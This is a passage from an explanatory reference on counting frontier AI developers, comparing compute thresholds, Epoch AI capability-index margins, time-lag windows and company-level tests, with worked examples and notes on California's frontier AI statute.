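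Developers can also train their models towards particular benchmarks or publish only their best results. Epoch AI deals with selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it has no equivalent remedy for models trained to do well on the tests. It reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train towards benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the scores understate how far behind these models are. If DeepSeek's September score were only 2.8 points too high, DeepSeek would drop out of the ten-point count.

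The hardest objection to answer is that one number can't describe a model that is good at some things and poor at others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that most of the variation in scores came from two factors, general capability and what he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

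General capability still predicts performance on most individual tests well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. That is accurate enough for a general count, but less reliable for classifying a developer near the cut-off. In July, xAI was six points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's overall index but only four behind on its coding agent index, where OpenAI led and Anthropic was second. With a five-point margin, xAI would count as a frontier developer for coding but not overall.

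The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the ECI, even though the questions would be the same. A narrower index may be better for a count with a specific purpose. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a regulator worried about hacking could apply a margin to the cybersecurity version.

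### Which leader to measure from

All these counts use the best model that outsiders have been able to test, though a developer may have kept a better one to itself.

Anthropic, for example, had at least one strong unreleased model in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, says that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, so its lead on this test doesn't show that it was better at everything.

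Using an unreleased model as the leader would shrink the count sharply. If Anthropic had an unreleased model five points above Claude Fable 5 in September, the ten-point cut-off would rise from 152.5 to 157.5, and the count would fall from eight developers to two. With a five-point margin, only Anthropic would be left.

Comparing Anthropic's best internal model with everyone else's best public model would be unfair to the other developers, who may also have better unreleased models. It would measure differences in release policy as well as in ability. A fair count needs to use only public models or only internal ones, and using internal ones would require every company to disclose its scores on the same tests. Anthropic's own ECI scores for Mythos Preview can't simply be added to Epoch AI's table, because Anthropic calculated them partly from internal benchmarks that Epoch AI doesn't use.

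For now, outsiders can verify a count only if it is based on public models, and verifiability is one of the three properties California's statute calls for. But a leading developer can make its rivals look closer by delaying a release. If Anthropic had held back Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro would have had the best score in September, and Moonshot and Google would have been within five points of it.

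## Counting by months behind the leader

Under a time-lag rule, a developer counts as frontier if its best model matches a level that the leader first reached no more than m months earlier, where m is the time-lag window. A gap of eight months is easier to picture than a gap of ten points on the ECI or a factor of ten in compute, and it gives a rough idea of how soon other developers will be able to do what the leader can do today.

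The rule works with any measure that ranks models, including training compute. It doesn't depend on how an index spaces its points. Stretching the top of the ECI scale would widen the gaps in points between the best models, but it wouldn't change when one model overtook another.

### How to work out a lag

The calculation has three steps:

1. Plot the best score that any developer had achieved by each date. The line looks like a staircase, with a step up at each new record.
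2. Find the date when the line first reached the developer's best score.
3. Subtract that date from the date of the count.

For example, in Epoch AI's table of data from 1 September 2026, Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3, scores 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had raised the record to 156.2 on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6 on 5 March, the first score above Kimi K3's. Moonshot was therefore 180 days, or 5.9 months, behind on 1 September.

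When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, Moonshot was only 4.4 months behind the leader. The lag then grew by a day every day, as it does for any developer that hasn't released a better model. Counting current frontier developers requires today's lag, but some published estimates give the lag on the day of release.

The three steps need an exception for record holders. Anthropic set the current record on 9 June, so following the steps literally would put it 2.8 months behind itself. The leader's lag should be zero, and a former leader's lag should start on the day another developer overtook it. OpenAI lost the lead on 9 June, so it was 2.8 months behind.

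A quick way to check whether a developer is inside an m-month window is to see if its score beats the record that stood m months earlier. On 1 September 2025 the record was GPT-5's 150.0, so under a 12-month window a developer needed a score above 150.0 to count on 1 September 2026.

The time-lag rule has an advantage over the other relative rules because its cut-off is known m months ahead. A developer planning a model in September 2026 could look up the score it would need the following spring, though that score could change slightly when Epoch AI refits the index. The developer couldn't be sure what its model would score.

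### Five, ten or twelve developers

These are the lags on 1 September 2026 for the 13 developers with the highest scores:

| Developer | Date the record passed its best score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Current leader | 0 |
| OpenAI | 9 June 2026 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot | 5 March 2026 | 5.9 |
| Google | 5 March 2026 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | 5 March 2026 | 5.9 |
| xAI | 5 February 2026 | 6.8 |
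| DeepSeek | 5 February 2026 | 6.8 |
| Meta | 5 February 2026 | 6.8 |
| Zhipu | 18 November 2025 | 9.4 |
| Thinking Machines | 7 October 2025 | 10.8 |
| MiniMax | 7 August 2025 | 12.8 |
| NVIDIA | 31 March 2025 | 17.1 |
| Mistral | 17 December 2024 | 20.5 |

A six-month window includes five developers, a 12-month window ten and an 18-month window twelve.

Each of the three counts includes or excludes a developer by less than 0.2 points. xAI misses the six-month window by 0.07 points, Thinking Machines makes the 12-month window by 0.17, and Mistral misses the 18-month window by 0.16. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for these scores are several points wide, so differences this small are not meaningful.

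One remedy is to treat nearly equal scores as a match. When Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models, it ignored differences of up to one point. Another is to replace the staircase with a smooth trend. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the record-setting models since the first reasoning models in September 2024, and a researcher can look up when that line passed each developer's score. The three methods give different counts:

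| Window | Staircase, exact match | Staircase, one-point tolerance | Straight-line trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 months | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 18 months | 12 | 13 | 11 |

The 12-month count hardly depends on the method, but the six-month count ranges from two to six depending on the method, and it also changes with the exact day. Moonshot, Google and Alibaba all reached a level that GPT-5.4 Pro had passed on 5 March. Unless they released something better, all three would leave the six-month window on 6 September, and the count would fall from five to two in less than a week.

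### From a compute ratio to months

A factor-of-ten rule is equivalent to some time window if the largest training run grows at a steady rate. Suppose it grows g-fold a year. Then t years ago it was g^t times smaller than today. A developer whose largest run is r times smaller than the leader's is where the leader was when g^t equalled r. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives:

months = 12 × log(r) ÷ log(g)

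At 4.6-fold growth a year, the rate in Epoch AI's median projection, a factor of ten corresponds to about 18 months. At twofold growth a year, it corresponds to about 40 months.

Even the past growth rate isn't known precisely. In 2024, Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3 times per year for the growth of the ten largest language models, so a tenfold gap could have meant a lag of 14 to 24 months.

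Between February 2025 and October 2026, the largest known run only about doubled in size, which is roughly 1.5-fold growth a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes nearly six years, and an 18-month window includes only developers within a factor of two of the leader. Unless much larger runs went undisclosed, anyone who chose an 18-month window in 2024 to approximate a factor of ten would now have a far stricter rule than they intended.

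The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the record rises in jumps. At the end of June 2025, Meta's and Google's largest known runs were about a ninth the size of Grok-3's, which the formula converts to a lag of 17 months. But nobody had a larger run than either of them until Grok-3 came out in February, so their measured lag was only about four months. An 18-month window would have included the same five developers as the factor-of-ten rule on that date. This was partly luck, because a 19-month window would have added Zhipu and ByteDance, whose level Google had passed in December 2023.

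Compute ratios are a poor guide to how far behind a developer is in capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year, that ratio would put each company more than 18 months behind. On the ECI in September 2026, Zhipu was 9.4 months behind and MiniMax was 12.8. The comparison is loose because total spending isn't the same as the size of the largest training run. Still, algorithmic efficiency and learning from rivals' models could both explain why the lags are shorter than the spending suggests.

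### Why faster progress changes the count

Converting a gap in scores is simpler, because the best ECI score has risen roughly in a straight line within each period:

months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

That rise has sped up. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points a year before then (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 points a year afterward (90% interval 13 to 18).

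The acceleration looks real, but its date is uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on the statistical test, but the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons also began growing faster in late 2024, by a smaller 40%. In the newer September 2026 data, Epoch AI separates the models by type instead of looking for a break, and finds gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

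At the two rates from the earlier analysis, the same rule means quite different things:

| | At 8.3 points a year | At 15.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-point margin in months | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| A 12-month window in points | 8.3 | 15.5 |

The rate of progress can change the count even if the gaps in points between developers stay the same. With the gaps from September 2026, a 12-month window would include eight developers if the record had risen steadily by 8.3 points a year. At 15.5 points a year it would include eleven, because Zhipu, Thinking Machines and MiniMax would be behind by less than a year's progress.

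The number of developers within a score margin changes in the opposite direction. If the lags in months stay fixed instead, a ten-point margin includes eleven developers at the slower rate and eight at the faster one. A researcher using a score margin could then report that the frontier had become more concentrated, while one using a time window found no change. Both would be right about what they measured, so anyone making a claim about the trend has to specify whether the gap is in points or months.

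Months are the better unit for estimating how soon a capability will spread, but points are better for measuring how far ahead the leader's model is today, because a six-month lag is a larger difference in ability when progress is fast.

### Published estimates of the lag

Most published estimates of lag are for countries or types of model. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, it took the best Chinese score and calculated how long ago the American record had passed it, applying the one-point tolerance.

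Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It again measured the lag day by day but used a looser test, counting an open model as caught up if it beat the older record holder in at least 5% of the index's resampled versions. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the average to six months. Either figure may be too low if open models' benchmark scores are inflated.

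An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put the open-weight lag at three months. The Chinese lag over much the same period was seven months, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference is real, because the open-weight group also includes Meta's Llama models, which were ahead of the Chinese ones for much of 2023 and 2024. The looser test probably explains much of the rest.

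The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates how far individual models lag behind the frontier. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own benchmarks and put the model about eight months behind. The lag is similar on the ECI. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, which the record had passed 8.5 months before the model's release. With a one-point tolerance, the lag would be 6.5 months.

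The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured open models on cybersecurity alone. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills and looked for closed models that performed about as well. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro came between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, released five and 8.5 months before it. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

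AISI found that the gap was shrinking, while Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight gap grew slightly. These findings don't necessarily conflict. The period Epoch AI studied ended in May, before GLM-5.2 came out, and a developer can catch up faster in cybersecurity than in general capabilities. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind at its release.

AISI's method can also give a shorter lag, because the closed model with the closest score isn't always the first to reach that level. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored slightly higher on the ECI in December 2025. If the same was true in cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind rather than four.

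Results for a single subject can also be much less certain than an overall score. When CAISI assessed Kimi K3's cyber ability, it had results from only one benchmark, which has 41 tasks on writing software exploits. The other models in the comparison had taken a wider range of tests, so CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval and called its comparison over time preliminary.

### A group is as close as its best member

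A group of developers is only as far behind as its most advanced member, so a single release can change the group's lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 contradicted estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. On 15 July the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which put China 7.1 months behind. Kimi K3 cut that to 4.4 months the next day, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax were no closer to the leader than before.

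The Axios headline relied on different tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at front-end coding on Arena, the voting site, so China had no lag on that measure.

A steady lag for China can also hide changes in which Chinese developer leads. In November 2025, CAISI judged another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable from any Chinese developer. By May 2026 Alibaba was ahead on the ECI, and in July Moonshot was ahead again.

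A group's lag isn't enough to determine how many of its developers fall within a given window. By 1 September, China was 5.9 months behind, so at least one Chinese developer was inside a six-month window. Moonshot and Alibaba both were, while the other three were between 6.8 and 12.8 months behind. Treating "China" as a single competitor would miss four of the five Chinese developers inside or near a one-year window.

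### Irregular releases

Because records come in jumps, a small improvement can change the lag a lot. In early September 2024, Alibaba's best model scored 125.3 on the ECI, less than a point below the original GPT-4. The record had passed that level with GPT-4's release in March 2023, so Alibaba was 18 months behind. On 19 September it released Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129.1, less than four points higher. That was above every record before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in June, so the lag fell to three months. Such swings are a good reason to use a tolerance. A tolerance of one point would have put Alibaba's lag before the release at under seven months.

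The underlying cause was GPT-4's long stay at the top, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a record run. It lasted 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus narrowly overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The leading score didn't change during that time, but the lag of every rival still below it grew by a day each day. Measured by score margin, those rivals would have been holding steady or catching up.

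### Which date to use

Analysts usually measure lags from release dates, because developers rarely publish the date when they finished training a model. If the leader delays a release, its rivals' lags therefore shrink, as do their gaps in points.

Even the release date can be ambiguous. Epoch AI lists two dates for OpenAI's o3, nearly four months apart. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, and outsiders could use it in April 2025. If the model OpenAI announced was as good as the one it released, using the earlier date would put NVIDIA 20.4 months behind in September 2026 instead of 17.1. NVIDIA would then drop out of the 18-month window, and the count would fall from twelve to eleven.

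The same applies to open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish its parameters on 27 July, so a count of open-weight developers should use the later date.

### Developers below the start of the record

A developer's lag can't be measured if the leader passed that developer's level before the data begins. The September 2026 table starts in early 2023, so at the end of 2023 no developer's measured lag could be more than about ten months. A 12-month window at that date would include every developer in the table, even Cerebras, whose model scored 82 when GPT-4 scored 126.

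For its study of the acceleration, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021. In that version, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 set a record of 118.6 in March 2022, and by the end of 2023 only OpenAI and Anthropic had beaten it. Including the earlier models therefore reduces the 12-month count to two.

Chinese developers had the same problem for longer. The reported maximum lag is 14 months because Epoch AI started its American record at GPT-4, which no Chinese model matched until May 2024, 14 months after its release. In the extended data, the best Chinese model before then was 01.AI's Yi-34B, which scored slightly below GPT-3.5. By April 2024 China was therefore about 25 months behind, although scores for models that old are very rough.

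## Deciding which organisation is the developer

All of these rules measure models and then credit each one to an organisation. Crediting GPT-4 to OpenAI is easy, but other cases call for a decision that can change the number of developers. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from twelve developers, but crediting the same models differently can give nine or ten.

### Developers that have stopped

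Inflection, an American start-up, announced Inflection-2 on 22 November 2023 and called it the second most capable language model in the world (Inflection AI, *Inflection-2*, 2023). The company had trained it on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips and planned to train larger models on a cluster of 22,000. Inflection-2.5 followed on 7 March 2024. Willison (2024), a programmer, wrote on his blog that the new model would be in the same class as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus if the company's claims were true.

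Twelve days after that release, Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's employees. According to the *Summary of phase 1 decision* by the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, they were almost the whole team, including two co-founders. The same day, Inflection AI announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that it would put more emphasis on supplying developers and businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, later ruled out joining the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips. But in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), White also said that Inflection was still making new models, and called it one of seven leaders in building frontier models.

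A cumulative count includes Inflection permanently. California's definition of a frontier developer, which has a higher threshold, is also cumulative because it covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no expiry date. An active count eventually drops Inflection, but it drops other developers too.

The table below uses a 12-month activity period, so it includes only developers that released a model on Epoch AI's list between 1 July 2024 and 30 June 2025. Where a developer released several such models, the table lists one.

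| Developer | Model | Released | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok-3 | February 2025 | Yes |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | Late 2024 | Yes |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | Yes |
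| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 14 June 2024 | No |
| Inflection | Inflection-2.5 | 7 March 2024 | No |
| Aramco | Metabrain AI | March 2024 | No |

The count falls from twelve to nine. It would be eight if ByteDance's model dated from May 2024, when the company first launched a version under that name.

The count depends a good deal on the exact date. It was ten a month earlier, when NVIDIA was still inside the window, and seven a month later, when Meta and Mistral had left it, even though Meta was training a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. An 18-month window would include all twelve. Companies often go a year or more between their largest models, so a 12-month window counts some as having stopped when they are only between models.

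The window is also slow to exclude a company that has really stopped competing. Almost all of Inflection's team left in March 2024, but Inflection-2.5 would have kept the company in a 12-month count until March 2025. To tell which companies are still competing, it helps to check their stated plans and current staff as well as their release dates.

### Models built on another company's model

NVIDIA isn't in the active count because of how the count treats modified models. In April 2025 it released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI doesn't count variants and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B separately. If a modified model inherited the compute of the original, NVIDIA would have been active in mid-2025. So would every other organisation that had recently released its own fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody knows how many there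 were.

California's definition of a frontier model adds the compute of the original training run to that of later fine-tuning. The text on the California Department of Technology's website refers to changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it doesn't specify what happens when a different company developed that model.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, uses Airbnb to illustrate the problem. The holiday rental company uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, and its revenue is above the $500 million at which most of the law's duties begin. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer, though it does nothing to advance the technology.

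Airbnb's own contribution would be tiny. Suppose it fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 on a billion tokens of customer conversations:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Alibaba used about 18,000 times as much compute to train the original Qwen model as Airbnb used to fine-tune it, so Airbnb's status would depend almost entirely on Alibaba's work. Airbnb wouldn't count as a frontier developer because that Qwen model is far below 10^26 FLOP, but it would count if it did the same fine-tuning on a model just above the threshold. Curl points out that Alibaba doesn't disclose Qwen's compute, so a company building on Qwen may not know whether the combined total is over the threshold, and the state may not know either.

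The statute gives some support for leaving Airbnb out. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and Airbnb would have used almost none. But the same sentence refers to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run, so a court could read it either way.

Leaving out the original compute creates the opposite risk. Curl names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which sell applications built on language models. Companies like these could fine-tune an open-weight model and offer customers a model close to the frontier without being covered by the law. Distillation from a larger model raises the same difficulty, and Curl suggests that the state may have to count the larger model's compute too.

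As a middle path, Curl proposes counting a model's cumulative compute but restricting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Those results are sensible, but it's less clear whether the rule would cover Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Harvey's whole business is AI, but applying the rule requires first deciding whether adapting someone else's model counts as AI development, which is the question the rule was supposed to settle. Curl accepts that the proposal has its own ambiguities.

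*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests in a footnote that lawmakers could instead give different duties to the original developer and a company that later modifies the model. For a count of developers, this would mean reporting one number for organisations that did the original training and another for those that only modified a model. Most people want the first number, which is also far easier to establish.

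### Where one company ends and another begins

In April 2023 Google combined two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. The same corporate group had owned both since 2014, so the merger reduced the number of labs but not the number of companies. The merger matters most for historical counts. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, the first two models above 10^23 FLOP were DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, and the next at a similar scale was Google's Meena, from 2020. Those three models come from two developers if each lab counts separately and from one if the corporate group counts as a single developer. A researcher who counts labs before the merger and companies after it would record a fall in 2023 that doesn't reflect any change in who could train large models. The count above 10^25 FLOP is unaffected because Google's first model at that scale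 came out after the merger.

A more recent merger did not change the number of developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes xAI as now part of SpaceX. SpaceX had no frontier model of its own, so the combined company replaces xAI in the count. The merger does affect tests of company size, because California includes affiliates' revenue in a developer's total.

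Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection is harder to classify. White insists that there was no acquisition, since Microsoft only licensed Inflection's technology and hired people who chose to leave. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) concluded that two enterprises had "ceased to be distinct", although the CMA cleared the deal in September 2024. It reasoned that a team and its know-how are the core of any business that develops these models, and that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop them. If a model is credited to the organisation that now employs the team that built it, Microsoft replaces Inflection on the mid-2025 list and the total is still twelve. Crediting the company that released the model is simpler and gives the same total, but it leaves out the organisation where most of the expertise went.

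Partnerships raise the question of how much influence one company must have over another for the two to count as one. In the Inflection case, the CMA treated OpenAI's products as part of Microsoft's activities because Microsoft's 2019 investment had let it materially influence OpenAI's policy. In March 2025, however, the CMA decided that the partnership didn't qualify for a merger investigation, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). These decisions are compatible because one company can influence another without a merger. The law firm Weil reports that the CMA also found that Google has no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, partly because their agreements on computing power and distribution aren't exclusive.

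Grouping every developer with its main backer would put OpenAI and Inflection under Microsoft, and Anthropic under Google, reducing the original twelve developers to ten. This seems too loose for most purposes, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with their backers' models and decide for themselves what to train, but it might suit a study of who profits from frontier AI.

A count also needs a rule for joint projects. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained the language model Megatron-Turing NLG together in 2021, and the rule could be to credit both companies or only a lead partner. Crediting both can make the industry look less concentrated than it is, since neither has necessarily shown it could do the work alone.

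### Counting by the size of the company

California has a separate category for well-resourced companies, called "large frontier developers". A company falls into this category if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to these companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

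The revenue condition excludes none of the leading developers. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only xAI and Anthropic have a model estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, and both companies pass the revenue test. OpenAI also passes, and it too has a model above that level if The New York Times' figure for GPT-6 Astra is right. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. xAI passes through SpaceX, and might pass on rental income alone, because Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent its data centres, which is up to thirty times the threshold. California counts revenue from any source, so a rich company can meet the condition without being a large AI developer.

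A better measure of size might be the computing power a developer has for all its AI work. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published estimates for five leading developers, covering research, training and the running of finished models. It expressed each total as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, based on how many 8-bit operations the chips can perform. These are the figures for the end of 2025:

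| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Ranking developers by total compute gives a quite different order from ranking them by largest training run. xAI's Grok-3 took three times as much compute to train as any other model on the mid-2025 list, but xAI comes last by total compute. One reason is that total compute includes serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A developer with a popular product therefore looks larger than one that uses the same amount of compute for research but has few users.

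The figures measure the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, so a count based on ownership would miss both. It would also exaggerate the size of Google's lab. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, but it rented many of them to other firms and used others for things like recommending content. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly under half. Epoch AI also has to separate the chips Meta uses to develop AI from those that run its advertising and social media feeds.

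Despite these difficulties, a company's total compute may be easier to estimate than a single training run. The widest interval in the table, Meta's, spans a factor of 2.7, while Epoch AI's probable range for Claude Opus 4's training compute spans a factor of four. OpenAI has published its data centres' electrical capacity for three years running, but it no longer publishes enough to work out each model's compute.

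Epoch AI (2026) chose these five developers rather than deriving them from a count. It started with the American developers it believed had the most compute, partly because it knows the American industry better. It says frontier developers should in principle also include less wealthy ones with competitive models, such as the leading Chinese labs. A cut-off at half of OpenAI's total would leave four of the five. A cut-off at a tenth would keep all five, but it would also require estimates for companies the explorer doesn't cover yet.

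### Judging the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should pick out companies directly. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

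Part of their case is that training compute is becoming harder to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or deploy a model that keeps learning from its users. States could disagree about whether each of these adds to the total, and a company could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold. Inconsistent answers are a real danger because New York and Illinois have already passed or drawn up frameworks inspired by California's (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

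Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks arise from a company as a whole. A developer might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, fail to screen its staff, or combine several small models into a dangerous system, and measuring a single model would not reveal these problems. They think the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do, so lawmakers would need to update the rule less often.

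A spending test also settles some of the awkward cases above. Inflection would drop out once it stopped spending heavily, with no need to choose an activity window. Airbnb could fine-tune Qwen without becoming a frontier developer, because the test would count its spending on general-purpose AI, not its revenue. The test still needs a rule for affiliates, since a company could divide its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious among so few firms.

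Bommasani and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite view a month earlier. They caution against generic tests of company size because small organisations can build very influential models. Their main example is DeepSeek, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also fairly small by conventional measures such as number of employees. A size test can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only exploring AI.

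The objection about huge companies is a good objection to a test of total revenue or headcount. It is weak against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI, and California avoids it by also requiring a large training run. The objection about DeepSeek is harder to answer. A developer that needs less money than its rivals can fall below a spending threshold for the same reason that it falls below a compute threshold, and a test that required meeting both thresholds would be even more likely to miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-based test would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

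## The same developers counted under each rule

The table below applies six rules to the same developers at three dates. The third date is 1 September 2026, when Epoch AI collected the scores for its last full ECI table. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, so later scores aren't on the same scale.

The counts are this reference's own calculation from Epoch AI's data, and the unit is the company that trained the model.

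| Rule | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP (cumulative) | 3 | 12 | 13 to 16 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP (cumulative) | 0 | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Trained one of the five largest runs | 3 or 4 | 4 | |
| Within ten ECI points of the leader | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Within 12 months of the leader on the ECI | 2 | 9 | 10 |

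No row applies an activity period, so an old model can still qualify its developer. In the first two rows, a company stays in the count once it qualifies. The other four compare each company's largest or best model so far with the leader on that date, so a company can drop out of the count.

The compute rows use Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, updated with newer estimates from its mid-2026 data. They include speculative estimates and count any model that ties with the cut-off after rounding. They leave out Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training in mid-2025. The score rows use Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The 12-month count for 2023 also needs scores from 2022, which come from Epoch AI's extended data.

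### A revised estimate for GPT-4.5

The mid-2025 list had two developers above 10^26 FLOP, xAI and Anthropic. The table has three because Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also lowered its estimate for Grok-3 from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes GPT-4.5 the largest known training run of mid-2025.

Epoch AI labels the new GPT-4.5 figure "Likely", a label that allows for a tenfold error in either direction. But there is separate evidence about the hardware. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the training cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and the training time at 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second, as in Epoch AI's projection of the largest runs, the low and high ends are:

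40,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

100,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (1.43 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Both are above 10^26, so OpenAI very probably belongs in the count. The case for counting Anthropic is much weaker because the newer data has no compute figure for Claude Opus 4, which leaves only the speculative 1.5 × 10^26 from the older list.

### Who counted at the end of 2023

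OpenAI, Google and Inflection had trained models with at least 10^25 FLOP. The largest run was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the factor-of-ten rule had a cut-off of 5.0 × 10^24 and included the same three companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 2 used 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run 30% larger would have qualified. That estimate is speculative, so Anthropic may well have met the cut-off.

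Four of the five largest runs were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and Inflection-2. The fifth could be Claude 2 or another Google model, such as PaLM 2, so the table gives three or four developers.

The score rules select different developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, 01.AI, Google and Stability AI were within ten points of GPT-4. Stability AI qualified with a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, although Meta itself was 12.6 points behind GPT-4. Excluding companies that only modified someone else's model would reduce the count to five.

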